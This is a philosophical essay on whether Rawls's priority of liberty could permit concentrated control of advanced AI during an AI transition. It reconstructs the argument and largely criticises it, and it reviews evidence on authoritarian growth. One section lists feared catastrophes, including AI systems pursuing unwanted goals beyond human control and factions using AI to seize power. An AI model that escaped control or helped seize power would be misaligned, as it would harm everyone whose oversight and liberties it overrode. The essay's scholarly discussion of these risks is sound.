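# Rawls's priority of liberty and the case for restricting basic liberties during an AI transition

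## Rawls's two principles and the argument from AI risk

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher in the liberal tradition. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), he set out a theory known as "justice as fairness". It describes a society whose members hold equal basic rights and share the gains of cooperation on terms that the worst-off could accept. One of its central rules, the priority of liberty, forbids a society to trade basic freedoms, such as the vote or freedom of conscience, for other social or economic gains, however large.

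Rawls qualified the rule in two ways. It binds a society only under "reasonably favorable conditions", and it lets a society restrict a basic liberty for the sake of liberty. Advanced AI may bring disasters on a scale Rawls never discussed. So someone could argue that one of these qualifications now applies and therefore permits a state, a company or a small group to take sole charge of the technology.

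### The principles and their order

Rawls reworded his principles more than once. In the later form of the first principle, which he gave in the lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls 1981), each person has an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", so long as everyone else can have a similar scheme. The lecture replied to criticisms by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society.

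In the earlier wording, Rawls promised "the most extensive total system" of liberties. The change to "adequate" matters for arguments about catastrophe because it leads readers to ask what the liberties must be adequate for, instead of adding them up and looking for the largest sum.

Rawls bases equal citizenship on two capacities, which he calls the two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and normally act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, or a view of what makes a life worth living. Anyone who has both powers to a minimum degree counts as an equal citizen. Differences in talent above that minimum may affect who gets a particular job or office, but they don't change anyone's political status. On this view, an engineer who understands AI far better than her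 neighbors isn't entitled to an extra vote.

The basic liberties are the ones people need in order to develop and use these powers over a whole life. Rawls gives them as a list:

- freedom of thought and liberty of conscience
- the political liberties (voting, holding office, taking part in political decisions) and freedom of association
- the freedoms that go with the liberty and integrity of the person
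- the rights and liberties that the rule of law covers

Rawls keeps the list short because each addition risks weakening the protection of the most essential items. The list includes personal property, under liberty of the person, but not a right to own means of production or natural resources, or freedom of contract in the laissez-faire sense. He also gives no special weight to "liberty as such". There is a general presumption against restricting conduct without good reason, but only the listed liberties have priority.

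That priority is a lexical order, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Suppose, for illustration, that each possible arrangement of society gets a pair of scores (*L*, *W*), where *L* measures how fully it secures the equal basic liberties and *W* measures how well it does on income and wealth. A lexical order ranks (*L*₁, *W*₁) above (*L*₂, *W*₂) if *L*₁ > *L*₂, or if *L*₁ = *L*₂ and *W*₁ > *W*₂, so no rise in *W* can make up for a fall in *L*.

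Suppose a group of citizens keeps using its votes to block policies that the economy needs to grow. Taking away the group's political liberties would make the country richer, including the group itself. Rawls's ordering of the two principles still forbids this trade, and he says explicitly that the ban holds even when the people who gain are the ones who lose the liberty.

This rule is very demanding. Rawls concedes that a lexical order seems to offend our sense of moderation and that, in general, such an order can't be strictly correct. He defends it as an approximation that holds under special though significant conditions. A lexical order also needs a first principle that a society can satisfy, since otherwise the second would never apply.

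### Why anyone would choose such a rule

Rawls argues for the principles with a thought experiment called the original position. Each citizen has a representative, and the representatives (Rawls calls them "the parties") must agree on principles for their society's main institutions. They deliberate behind a "veil of ignorance", which means they don't know the race, sex, class, talents, religion or life plans of the people they represent, or even which generation those people belong to. They know general facts about economics, psychology and social life. They choose from a short list of traditional theories. The main rival to Rawls's principles on that list is utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce the most welfare.

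A party's citizen may turn out to belong to a small, unpopular religion. If the party accepts a principle that lets the majority suppress such religions whenever average welfare would rise, it risks something the citizen may be unable to give up. Rawls's principles guarantee equal liberty, and he thinks the parties will choose that guarantee. He also argues that free people, as he conceives them, care most about being able to examine and change their aims, whatever their current aims are, and that parties who know this will put the liberties that protect this ability ahead of money.

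Many philosophers have found the priority of liberty unconvincing. In *The Priority of Liberty*, Taylor (2014) reports that Brian Barry called it "outlandishly extreme" and that Hart thought it dogmatic. Taylor wants to defend it, but he thinks only one of the three arguments he finds for it in Rawls can justify it.

The argument from self-respect is that citizens need equal liberties to respect themselves. Taylor replies that this may well be true, but showing that liberties serve something very important doesn't show that nothing could outweigh them. The argument from religious liberty is stronger, because believers may be psychologically incapable of obeying a law that forbids their worship. It also applies to bodily integrity but is weaker for freedom of speech, which stable democracies restrict in various ways without driving anyone to despair. The remaining argument appeals to the interest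 in forming and revising one's own aims, and Taylor thinks a reconstructed version of it succeeds.

Taylor acknowledges that even the reconstructed version gives no particularly compelling defense of the political liberties, the rights to vote and to hold office. He offers a repair, but it requires giving up Rawls's claim that political and civil liberties have equal weight. Rawls had allowed that the role of the political liberties might be largely instrumental, a means of protecting the other liberties, and thought this was enough to include them among the basic liberties. The gap matters here because political liberty is the first thing that concentrated control of AI would take away.

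### The general conception

The two principles in their lexical order form what Taylor and others call the special conception of justice. A looser view, the general conception, underlies it. Its single rule covers everything Rawls counts as a social value, from freedoms and opportunities to money and the conditions that let people respect themselves. A society should share these equally unless everyone gains from an unequal division. This rule gives liberty no special status. Rawls imagines people who seem willing to give up certain political rights in return for significant economic gains. The general conception allows this exchange if it improves everyone's position, but the special conception forbids it.

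Rawls applies the special conception only under reasonably favorable conditions, roughly those in which a society could establish the basic liberties and let people fully exercise them if it had the political will. In worse conditions the general conception applies, and he accepts denying equal liberty only where a society must do so to reach a state in which everyone can enjoy the liberties.

This connects with the distinction between ideal and nonideal theory, which runs through all of Rawls's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls* explains that ideal theory assumes people are generally willing to comply with the principles of justice and social conditions are reasonably favorable. Nonideal theory addresses what justice requires when either assumption fails, whether because of natural limits and historical misfortune or because of injustice.

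### AI and the feared catastrophes

As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. The methods for making them pursue the goals their developers intend, and for monitoring whether they do, remain imperfect. People who worry about where this leads mostly fear three catastrophes. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue goals that nobody wanted and people can no longer stop them. In mass-casualty misuse, a small group uses AI to kill huge numbers of people, for instance by designing a pathogen. In a seizure of power, a government, a company or a faction uses AI to rule without the soldiers, officials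 and voters whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

The philosophers Porter and Gibbons observe in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that Rawls never addresses existential risk, and that almost no one in the vast literature on his theory has done so either. Writers have applied Rawls's theory to other questions about AI. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI increasingly shapes a society's basic institutions and so must meet egalitarian standards of justice. His argument concerns how to share benefits and burdens fairly and does not address the danger of catastrophe.

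Porter and Gibbons use Rawls's terms to define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and exercise the two moral powers. Extinction and a worldwide system of oppression from which people could never recover would both qualify, so a seizure of power can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. A pandemic that killed a large part of humanity but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century, from all sources, is roughly one in six.

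They then take the question to the original position. The parties don't know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that made catastrophe harder to prevent. And the parties know some unflattering general facts about democracy:

- Voters have little reason to inform themselves, since learning about politics costs a lot and one vote changes almost nothing.
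- They have equally little reason to correct their biases, and their friends may punish them for trying.
- Politicians who want re-election favor benefits that show up soon and leave the costs to people who can't yet vote.

Porter and Gibbons therefore doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk, and they conclude that the parties have some reason to drop equal political liberty as a requirement of justice. They consider this reason significant, but say it may not be decisive once the parties weigh everything else, including self-respect. Dropping the requirement would let societies experiment with nondemocratic systems that still meet every other requirement of the two principles, including liberty of conscience. Porter and Gibbons explicitly decline to extend the argument to autocratic and arbitrary government.

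### The argument for concentrated control

The argument for concentrated control goes much further than that. Concentrated control means an arrangement in which one state, company or small group decides how advanced AI is built and used, without equal political control by the people it affects. Actual proposals for controlling AI vary widely, and many fall well short of this. The argument below is a reconstruction that uses both of Rawls's qualifications, though neither Rawls nor Porter and Gibbons make it.

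Three premises are common ground:

1. During the AI transition, the period in which AI comes to match and then exceed human experts across most work, humanity faces a serious risk of existential catastrophe.
2. Concentrated control would lower that risk further than any arrangement that leaves the basic liberties equal and intact.
3. Concentrated control restricts basic liberties, equal political liberty above all.

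Route one goes through the threshold:

4. The priority of liberty binds a society only under reasonably favorable conditions.
5. A serious risk of existential catastrophe makes conditions unfavorable.
6. So the priority lapses, and the general conception takes over, which permits unequal liberties when everyone benefits.
7. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of existential catastrophe, so justice permits concentrated control.

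Route two goes through the exception:

8. The priority of liberty still binds, but it lets a society restrict a basic liberty for the sake of liberty.
9. An existential catastrophe would end everyone's basic liberties for good.
10. Restrictions that lower the risk of so great a loss therefore serve liberty itself, and justice permits concentrated control.

The two routes contradict each other about the present, since one requires the priority of liberty to be in force now and the other requires that it not be. A defender can still offer them as alternatives, arguing that the priority doesn't apply if conditions are unfavorable and that its exception applies if they are favorable.

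The routes also allow different reasons. Under the general conception all social values count, so someone arguing from the threshold could cite the wealth that well-managed AI might bring, as long as everyone benefits. Someone arguing from the exception can appeal only to liberty, so she has to describe the danger as a danger to liberty. This is easy to do with a permanent dictatorship, but for extinction she has to add that dead people have no liberties to exercise.

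Both routes depend on premise 2, a claim about how institutions behave that doesn't follow from anything in Rawls. The premise must also hold for total risk. A single controller might stop reckless competitors and keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, but in doing so acquire the means to seize power. The defender needs the first effect to outweigh the second. Porter and Gibbons don't supply that premise. They hold that nobody currently knows which political system would minimize existential risk, which is why they recommend experiments.

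## What "reasonably favorable conditions" means and whether AI risk removes them

Route one, the argument from the threshold, depends on premise 5, that a serious risk of existential catastrophe makes conditions unfavorable. Rawls never considered whether it does. He defined favorable conditions in a few lines, and he changed his mind about why the priority of liberty should apply only once they exist.

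### Rawls's definition

Rawls defines "reasonably favorable conditions" in the second section of his 1981 lecture. They are conditions under which a society could establish the basic liberties and let people fully exercise them, given the political will. Whether they hold depends on the society's culture, traditions, acquired skill in running institutions and level of economic advance, which "need not be especially high." Rawls adds that other things no doubt matter too, but he doesn't name them.

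A society can have reasonably favorable conditions without much wealth, but it needs established political habits and skill in running institutions. A country with low average incomes can meet the standard if its judges decide cases by the law, its officials know how to run an election and its losing candidates accept defeat. A country newly rich from oil may not meet it if it has no trained judges and no experience of peaceful opposition.

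Rawls's definition of favorable conditions does not include political will. Suppose the legislature of a rich country with experienced courts refuses to let a minority vote. The country lacks only the will to secure equal political liberty, so its conditions are favorable. The priority of liberty therefore applies there, and the legislature is violating it. If a lack of will counted as an unfavorable condition, a government could escape the rule by refusing to follow it. Rawls says that in a society like his own, part of the political task is to help create the will.

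The line between unfavorable conditions and a lack of political will isn't sharp. Culture is on the list of conditions, and widespread contempt for a minority could count as either culture or a lack of will. Still, the distinction removes part of the case for route one. Suppose a legislature could require safety tests for advanced AI, pay competent inspectors and close the laboratories that fail, but does nothing because its members fear losing their seats. The resulting danger comes from a lack of will, so it doesn't justify the legislature in telling citizens that the priority of their liberties has lapsed.

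A defender of route one has a stronger argument if they point to dangers that a society couldn't remove even if it were willing to. Perhaps nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, or a rival state will race ahead whatever this one does. Rawls's definition gives little guidance on foreign dangers, because the lecture treats society as closed, meaning that people enter it only by birth and leave it only by death.

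### Why the priority of liberty waits for a threshold

In the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defended the threshold by arguing that as a society grows richer, further economic gains matter less to its members compared with liberty, and their interest in liberty grows as they become better able to use it. A hungry farmer may have good reason to trade his vote for grain, but his well-fed grandchildren have less. Beyond some point, on this argument, it no longer makes sense to give up liberty for economic gain.

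The marginal argument does not establish the lexical priority of liberty. Let *r*(*W*) stand for the extra wealth that would compensate a person with wealth *W* for a small loss of liberty. Rawls's premises support the claim that *r* rises with *W*, but a lexical order requires that no amount of wealth would compensate her, and *r* can keep rising without ever becoming infinite. If *r* doubles whenever wealth doubles, a citizen who would have accepted a thousand dollars for the loss will require two thousand after her wealth doubles, but she will still accept that amount. Barry (1973), who examined at length Rawls's claim to have deduced his two principles, called the priority of liberty outlandishly extreme, which is a fair charge against the marginal argument.

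Hart read Rawls as claiming to show that every rational, self-interested person would prefer liberty to other goods, and he disagreed. He suspected that Rawls had, without saying so, given the parties in the original position his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who values political activity and service to others too much to trade them for comfort. A person without that ideal might sensibly make that trade.

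In the lecture, Rawls concedes that Hart was right to find the grounds given in 1971 unconvincing, and that some liberal conception of the person underlies the argument. But he identifies it as the conception of citizens who are free and equal because they have the two moral powers, and such citizens needn't care much for politics. In a footnote on the last page, he also withdraws the marginal argument. That argument treats liberty and wealth as goods on one scale with a shifting rate of exchange, but the next paragraph of the 1971 text relies on a hierarchy of interests, which allows no such rate. In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls calls this "a serious mistake." He had corrected it in 1975 for the German translation, but the English revised edition came out only in 1999.

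The withdrawal matters for AI because the old argument would have strongly supported route one. If the priority of liberty rests on how much people value liberty at the margin, then anything that makes other goods more valuable can undo it. A credible threat of extinction makes safety far more valuable, so a society could fall back below the threshold just because its members had come to care more about safety, even if its courts and income were unchanged. The hierarchy of interests rules this out, because a society falls below the threshold only if something changes the conditions that let people use their liberties.

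In the rewritten section 82 of the book, Rawls ranks the freedom to revise one's aims, along with fundamental aims such as religious ones, above the means of getting what one wants. He says a society can sometimes restrict the basic liberties because people may need certain social conditions, and some satisfaction of "needs and material wants," before they can realize these higher interests. Once the society has attained these conditions, the higher interests govern "from then on."

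### Taylor's reconstruction

Taylor (2003), in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, thinks the hierarchy is the right kind of argument but calls Rawls's version radically incomplete. Rawls doesn't explain exactly what the highest-order interest is or why it outranks every other interest, so he may only have moved the problem from goods to interests. The interest also requires more than liberties. Freedom of speech does little for a person's view of life if she has nowhere to meet others and nothing to read. If meeting places and books are as indispensable as free speech, it is hard to see why free speech should come first.

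Taylor answers the first two worries with Kant's idea of autonomy. He takes the highest-order interest to be an interest in rationality, meaning the ability to stand back from one's desires, drop some, encourage others and arrange the rest into a plan of life. Taylor holds that a person who sacrificed this interest would live like an animal, driven from impulse to impulse, and that no other kind of gain could make up for that.

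He answers the worry about halls and books with the threshold. The priority of liberty begins only when people have the other goods that rationality needs. He considers three places to put the line, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Formal threshold:** the society can afford courts and police that define and protect the basic liberties, and most citizens and officials respect the rule of law.
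- **Weak substantive threshold:** people can also form life plans in a meaningful way, because they have schools, media, public forums and enough leisure to use them.
- **Strong substantive threshold:** people can also advance their plans, with access to professional training, start-up money for businesses and grants for art and science.

Taylor arrives at the weak substantive threshold by eliminating the other two. He rejects the strong threshold because it would withhold people's freedom to choose their aims until they had the means to pursue them, which reverses the hierarchy. He finds the formal threshold too low. On his account the liberties have only instrumental value, so if violating them is the best way to bring a poor society to the point where people can plan their lives, refusing to do so would "fetishize" them.

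This last step gives route one some philosophical support. If the liberties matter only because they serve the interest in rationality, and concentrated control of AI would best protect that interest from extinction, then refusing concentrated control might look like a fetish too. Taylor says that societies above the threshold can no longer sacrifice basic liberties for lower goods, such as income. But this rule doesn't clearly exclude sacrificing them to preserve the interest they serve, which is what the defender of concentrated control proposes. However, she is then no longer arguing about the threshold. She is restricting liberties for the sake of what they protect, which is much closer to route two and has to meet the conditions Rawls attaches to it.

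Some Rawlsians don't want to rest the priority of liberty on Kant's view of autonomy, because many religious and utilitarian citizens would reject that view. Taylor thinks this is a problem for Rawls's later work. Whitfield (2009), in *The Priority of Liberty: Political not Kantian*, replies that Rawls doesn't need Kant's view. Whitfield relies instead on what Rawls calls the strains of commitment, which require that the parties not agree to principles they might be unable to honor. Anyone could turn out to hold convictions as firm as those of Socrates, so the parties can't accept terms that Socrates would refuse, even if few people have been like him.

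If Whitfield is right, route one faces a further difficulty that he doesn't discuss. A believer who couldn't obey a ban on her worship in safe times would be no more able to obey one during a dangerous AI transition. The objection is weaker for the right to vote, because far fewer people would find losing it impossible to live with.

### Present use or lasting security

Rawls's definition leaves open whether favorable conditions depend only on the present or also on the future. On what can be called the present reading, conditions are favorable if a society can establish the liberties and its members can exercise them now. The security reading also requires that the liberties be reasonably safe from future destruction.

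AI risk bears mainly on the security reading. The chance of a catastrophe in 2035 doesn't stop courts from sitting, congregations from meeting or officials from counting votes in 2026. A society can face such a risk and still have the culture, skills and income that Rawls lists. So premise 5 depends on the security reading.

Rawls offers some support for counting safety from future destruction among the reasonably favorable conditions. He wants the liberties to secure the development and exercise of the moral powers over a complete life, and a scheme that will collapse when its citizens are thirty can't do that. He also thinks of society as a scheme of cooperation that runs from one generation to the next. "Effective establishment" suggests that the liberties must be likely to last. Nobody would say that a town had effectively established free speech if an army that would abolish it was a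 day's march away. Finally, Rawls's list of conditions is open, so safety from destruction could be among the "other things."

None of this settles the matter, because the complete life and the succession of generations belong to Rawls's account of what the liberties are for, and he doesn't mention either when he defines the threshold. His lecture's clearest reference to lasting liberty is a phrase about the social conditions necessary for the "enduring exercise" of the liberties. It comes a page or so before the definition, where he explains why a society may regulate its liberties, as rules of order regulate a debate. He was plainly thinking about how liberties last, and his answer was to adjust them while preserving the central range of each. Every condition he names is something a society already has or lacks, and he applies the test to "our country today."

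The security reading also needs a cutoff for how much risk is compatible with favorable conditions, because no society has ever been certain to survive and its liberties can only be safe to some degree. If Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century is spread evenly, the yearly risk *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 5/6, which makes *p* about 0.18 percent and the risk over a life of eighty years about 14 percent. Rawls gives no cutoff for deciding whether that is too high, so a defender of route one who picks one has to justify it on grounds other than that AI risk exceeds it.

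Porter and Gibbons point to a passage in Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* that may also seem to help the defender. It accepts a principle prior even to the first, which requires a society to meet citizens' basic needs, at least those that must be met before citizens can understand their rights and liberties and use them fruitfully. They observe that existential risk threatens both society's ability to meet these needs and life itself, and they take this as a reason for the parties to care greatly about reducing it. The defender could go further and say that a society under such a threat hasn't yet satisfied the prior principle, so its liberties have to wait.

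That reads too much into the principle. People who have food, shelter, medicine and schooling have their basic needs met, even if they may lose these things in ten years. The principle also has lexical priority over the basic liberties, so if it required safety from every threat to life, the slightest danger would override them all. A government could ban any public meeting because meetings spread disease. If the principle requires only that people be provided for, it explains why a starving society may put food first, but it gives a well-fed society no reason to give up the vote.

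The defender would do better to argue that future danger impairs people's exercise of liberty in the present. In his 2014 chapter, Taylor writes that a continual, looming threat of violent death from civil unrest or unchecked crime would make it difficult to exercise rationality fully. Someone who expects to die this year has little use for the freedom to revise her plan of life. AI risk could perhaps have the same effect if most citizens came to believe that a catastrophe was a year or two away and stopped studying, saving and having children. But Taylor's example is of people who fear violence where they live, and he uses it to argue for a minimum of physical security, which he counts among the basic liberties. Most people rarely think about a 14 percent risk over a lifetime, and it hasn't stopped them from making plans.

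### The nuclear comparison

When Rawls gave his lecture at the University of Michigan in April 1981, the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. He still took it as sufficiently evident that reasonably favorable conditions existed in his country. If the security reading were correct, and a serious risk of existential catastrophe were enough to make conditions unfavorable, he should have said that conditions there were unfavorable.

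Porter and Gibbons make this comparison while answering an objection to their own argument against requiring equal political liberty. The objection is that every society, even an affluent one, always faces some danger of extinction or collapse, so perhaps circumstances are never favorable. If so, Rawls's two principles don't yet apply anywhere, and existential risk can't count against a requirement that isn't in force. This extends route one's reasoning from the AI transition to all of history.

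Porter and Gibbons reply that Rawls must have thought conditions can be favorable in a society that hasn't dealt effectively with an existential risk. He meant his principles to govern democratic regimes "as we know them," and he said that conditions in his own country were favorable. Yet he and his country both knew about at least one existential risk, nuclear holocaust, which the country had failed to minimize and had arguably made worse.

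Rawls could still change his view and say that conditions are never favorable, but Porter and Gibbons think this would come at "a heavy price." His theory could no longer be what he called realistically utopian, a description of the best society people can hope for, given what they are like. Its central rule would apply only in a world without existential risk, and no known democracy will ever exist in such a world. The defender of route one would face the same problem. She wants to show that Rawls's theory permits concentrated control during the AI transition, but her argument would imply that the priority of liberty has never bound anyone, including governments that jailed their critics in quiet times.

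The comparison rests on a single sentence, which Rawls offered as an assumption and in which he didn't mention nuclear weapons. That sentence is good evidence of how he used the phrase "reasonably favorable conditions," but weaker evidence that he had weighed the question and decided it.

The defender can also accept the comparison and claim that AI is worse. Perhaps the risk from AI is several times what the nuclear risk was in 1981, or is concentrated in a few years instead of spread over a century. This is a sensible reply, and it avoids the earlier serious difficulty, because a society could return to favorable conditions once the AI transition was over. But it changes premise 5, which would now require a risk far greater than the one Rawls's own society lived with, not just a "serious" one. The defender has to say how much greater and give evidence that AI reaches that level. People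 who study AI disagree widely about the size of the risk, so she would be asking citizens to give up their equal standing on the basis of a disputed estimate.

### Events that would cross the threshold

On this reading, AI makes conditions unfavorable only when a society can no longer secure the basic liberties even though most of its members want to. Taylor's formal threshold, which includes courts, police and general respect for the rule of law, works as a first test. Rawls and Taylor wrote about societies that haven't yet reached the threshold, and neither describes a rich democracy that falls back below it, so the cases here are illustrations.

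Courts could fail if an AI-run attack on computer networks wiped out the records of who owns what and who is in custody and why, along with their backups. Judges might be willing to hear cases but have no means of deciding them. A two-week outage wouldn't be enough to remove reasonably favorable conditions, since courts have closed for storms and epidemics without anyone concluding that the country had become unfit for liberty. The damage would have to last despite officials' efforts to repair it.

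A similar test applies to elections. Misleading many voters with convincing fakes is a serious wrong, but conditions are still reasonably favorable if a court can annul the result and officials can hold the vote again. Those conditions would be in doubt if nobody could establish who was entitled to vote or what the count had been, and repeating the election wouldn't help.

The clearest case is a collapse in the supply of power, water and food. Suppose someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills a large share of the people who run power stations, waterworks and food distribution, and the survivors spend their days looking for food. They would fall below Taylor's weak substantive threshold, which requires leisure and working public forums, and the prior principle about basic needs would apply to them directly. The survivors might rebuild, so an event can make conditions unfavorable without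 being an existential catastrophe. If humanity went extinct, there would be no society for the threshold to apply to.

A slower loss of skill might matter as much, since Rawls counts acquired skill in running institutions among the conditions. If AI systems took over the work of clerks, judges and election officials for a generation, people might lose the ability to do that work, or to tell whether the systems were doing it properly. The society could by then be very rich but less able than a poor one to establish its liberties by its own efforts. Concentrating control would hardly remedy this, since even fewer people would have any practice in governing.

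On Rawls's definition, conditions would still be favorable even if a faction used AI to take over the government, closed the courts and cancelled elections. The trained judges would still be alive, the economy would still work, and most citizens would remember how to vote. Only the rulers' political will would be missing, and Rawls's definition doesn't count that. The priority of liberty would therefore still bind the new rulers, and they couldn't use the damage they had caused to justify their rule. Conditions would become unfavorable only if the dictatorship lasted long enough to destroy the society's culture and skills.

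Conditions can also be unfavorable for one liberty and not for another. Rawls suggests that unequal political liberty might conceivably have been a permissible adjustment to eighteenth-century conditions, but that slavery, serfdom and religious intolerance certainly weren't. By the same reasoning, a country that couldn't hold a reliable election after an AI attack would have a reason to postpone the election but no reason to censor sermons.

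In each case where conditions do fall below the threshold, the damage has already happened. On the present reading, then, route one could excuse emergency rule after a collapse, and only as a way back to equal liberty, but it couldn't justify concentrating control in advance to prevent one. A critic may find it absurd that the threshold makes no allowance for an impending collapse, but Rawls has a separate rule for restricting a liberty while the priority of liberty is still in force. Under that rule, a government that wants to act before the courts close has to show that its restrictions serve liberty itself.

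## The claim that authoritarian rule must come before liberty

Rulers of poor countries have often argued that their countries need firm government first to grow rich, and that liberty can come later. This is, in effect, the excuse that Rawls grants to societies below the threshold. Someone who wants concentrated control of AI can make the same argument with safety in place of wealth. The older argument should be examined first because economists have had decades of data to test it on.

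### The Lee thesis

People usually link the argument with Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen calls it the "Lee hypothesis" and reports that Lee defended authoritarian arrangements as a means to economic success. Lee also championed "Asian values," the idea that Asian cultures care more about order than freedom. That is a different argument, since it gives no reason to introduce liberty even after a country becomes rich.

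The promise of later liberty is clearer in the Western social science of the time. *Democracy and Development* (Przeworski, Alvarez and colleagues, 2000) quotes the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Joan Nelson, who wrote in 1976 that political participation "must be held down, at least temporarily," for the sake of development. Many scholars also believed that development would lead to democracy, and therefore that a dictatorship that succeeded in developing its country would bring about its own end.

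The thesis therefore combines a causal claim, that a poor country grows faster under authoritarian rule than it would as a democracy, with a moral claim, that faster growth justifies making people wait for their liberties. The moral claim also depends on a prediction that the wait will end.

Przeworski and Limongi (1993), in *Political Regimes and Economic Growth*, describe two mechanisms that are supposed to explain the faster growth. The first is that poor people want to consume now, so unions and voters push for higher wages and benefits, which leaves less for investment, whereas a dictator can force the country to save. The second is that a government that firms and unions can't lobby is free to choose policies that help the whole economy. Przeworski and Limongi note that neither account explains why a dictator, who can ignore everyone else as well as the lobbies, would want to do these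 things.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore

These three countries are the best evidence for the thesis. All of them grew very fast under authoritarian governments, and South Korea and Taiwan later became democracies. But their admirers picked them out after they had succeeded. Przeworski and colleagues list the countries that looked like economic "tigers" at one time or another. Communist Romania, whose methods few people now recommend, grew fastest in the 1950s, at least by its own statistics. Brazil had its economic "miracle" under military government in the early 1970s. The three East Asian countries were the tigers of the 1980s, and China was the tiger of the 1990s.

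For every such miracle, the same book reports, several other dictatorships ruined their countries with grandiose projects or stole the money. Democracies also had good and bad decades but didn't reach either extreme. Przeworski and Limongi compare Park Chung-hee of South Korea, remembered as a builder, with Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, remembered as a thief, and add that no theory predicts which kind of ruler a country will get. A poor country in 1960 could choose dictatorship, but it couldn't choose whether the results would be like Park's or Mobutu's.

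Sen makes a similar point with Botswana, a democracy that was also one of the fastest-growing countries in the world. Its record alone doesn't show that democracy causes growth. He also argues that economists understand fairly well what worked in East Asia: openness to competition, use of world markets, widespread schooling, land reform, and public incentives to invest and export. He thinks a democracy could have adopted all of these policies.

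A less obvious selection problem affects even studies that count every country. Przeworski and Limongi averaged growth in ten South American countries from 1946 to 1988 and got 2.15 percent a year under authoritarian governments and 1.31 percent under democratic ones. They then generated 5,000 artificial histories in which the type of government had no effect on growth. The two types differed only in that authoritarian governments were less likely than democracies to survive bad economic performance, as in the real data. The artificial histories reproduced the observed gap exactly, because dictatorships that did badly dropped out of the record, which raised the average for dictatorships as a group.

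A simple average can also wrongly favor democracy, as it would in a world Przeworski and colleagues describe, where democracies are the ones that collapse in hard times. Raw growth rates alone therefore can't show how a type of government affects growth.

Even if the South American gap were real, an authoritarian economy growing at 2.15 percent a year would double in about 33 years, and a democratic one growing at 1.31 percent would double about twenty years later, in about 53. The democracy's citizens could vote throughout. Under Rawls's general conception, the question is whether a society *must* deny equal liberty to reach better conditions, and a faster authoritarian route doesn't show that it must.

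### Larger studies of growth

Many statistical studies had been published by 1993, but they had settled very little. Przeworski and Limongi found 18 studies with 21 results, of which eight favored democracy, eight favored authoritarianism and five showed no difference. Eight of the eleven results published before 1988 favored authoritarianism, and none of those published later did. Since differences in samples and periods didn't seem to explain the change, Przeworski and Limongi raised the possibility that the researchers' ideology had influenced the results.

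Their later book with Alvarez and Cheibub covered 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. Przeworski and colleagues tried to correct for selection and concluded that the findings "dispel any notion of a trade-off between democracy and development."

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, went further. They used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counted a country as democratic only when several sources agreed, which gave them 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. They noticed that income tends to dip just before a country democratizes. A study that overlooks the dip compares a country in a slump with countries that aren't in one, and will misjudge what democracy did. So they estimated the effect in three ways:

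- They compared countries over time, allowing for permanent differences between countries and for each country's recent income. Income per person came out about 20 percent higher 25 years after a lasting move to democracy than it would otherwise have been.
- They modeled which countries were likely to democratize, given their recent income, and reweighted the comparison accordingly. The gain was 20 to 25 percent.
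- They used the fact that countries often democratize in regional waves. A wave among the neighbors makes a country more likely to change for reasons unconnected with its own economy. The gain was about 25 percent.

A gain of 20 percent over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is modest but worth having. The effect didn't depend on a country's initial level of development, which is the most damaging result for the Lee thesis. If poor countries weren't ready for democracy, the benefit should have shrunk or vanished among them. The benefit was larger where more people had secondary schooling, so a defender of the thesis could still say that schools should come first, but a country can build schools without authoritarian rule.

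Later work has made the 20 percent estimate less certain. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, Eberhardt showed that dropping a small number of observations changes the results. After allowing the effect to differ between countries, Eberhardt still found a positive long-run effect, but about half as large. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) re-estimates the immediate effect and gets similar figures, but they are no longer statistically significant when the sample includes only the 73 countries that changed their type of government.

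*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) separates full autocracies from hybrid regimes, which combine weak democratic institutions with little accountability. In data on about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, hybrids have incomes about 20 percent lower than either democracies or autocracies. On this classification, full autocracies do neither noticeably worse nor noticeably better than democracies. That is less damaging to Lee's thesis than the 2019 study was, but the thesis needs autocracies to do better. The hybrid result is also awkward for anyone who expects a gradual opening, because hybrid regimes last almost fifteen years on average, and Campos and colleagues find that their poor performance isn't just an effect of passing through a transition.

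Economists still disagree about whether democracy is good for growth, a question that Narita (2021, revised April 2025) calls "increasingly debatable." But an open question is not enough to support the Lee thesis, under which people would give up their political liberties for a gain in growth. After some sixty years of research, there is no dependable evidence of that gain.

The prediction that authoritarian rule will eventually give way to liberty has mixed support at best. South Korea held a free presidential election in 1987, 26 years after the coup that brought Park to power. Taiwan's voters first chose their president directly in 1996, 47 years after the government imposed martial law. Singapore is now one of the richest countries in the world, but Lee's party has governed it continuously since 1959. In the 2019 study, Acemoglu and colleagues found that a country's level of income had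 no effect on whether it democratized. Temporary falls in income did make democratization more likely, which is nearly the opposite of liberty following economic success.

### Sen's replies

Sen thinks the statistics, taken together, make it hard to reject the view that political rights and growth have no relation in either direction. He concludes that if liberty does not reduce growth, and matters for its own sake, then the case for liberty holds even if it brings no economic benefit.

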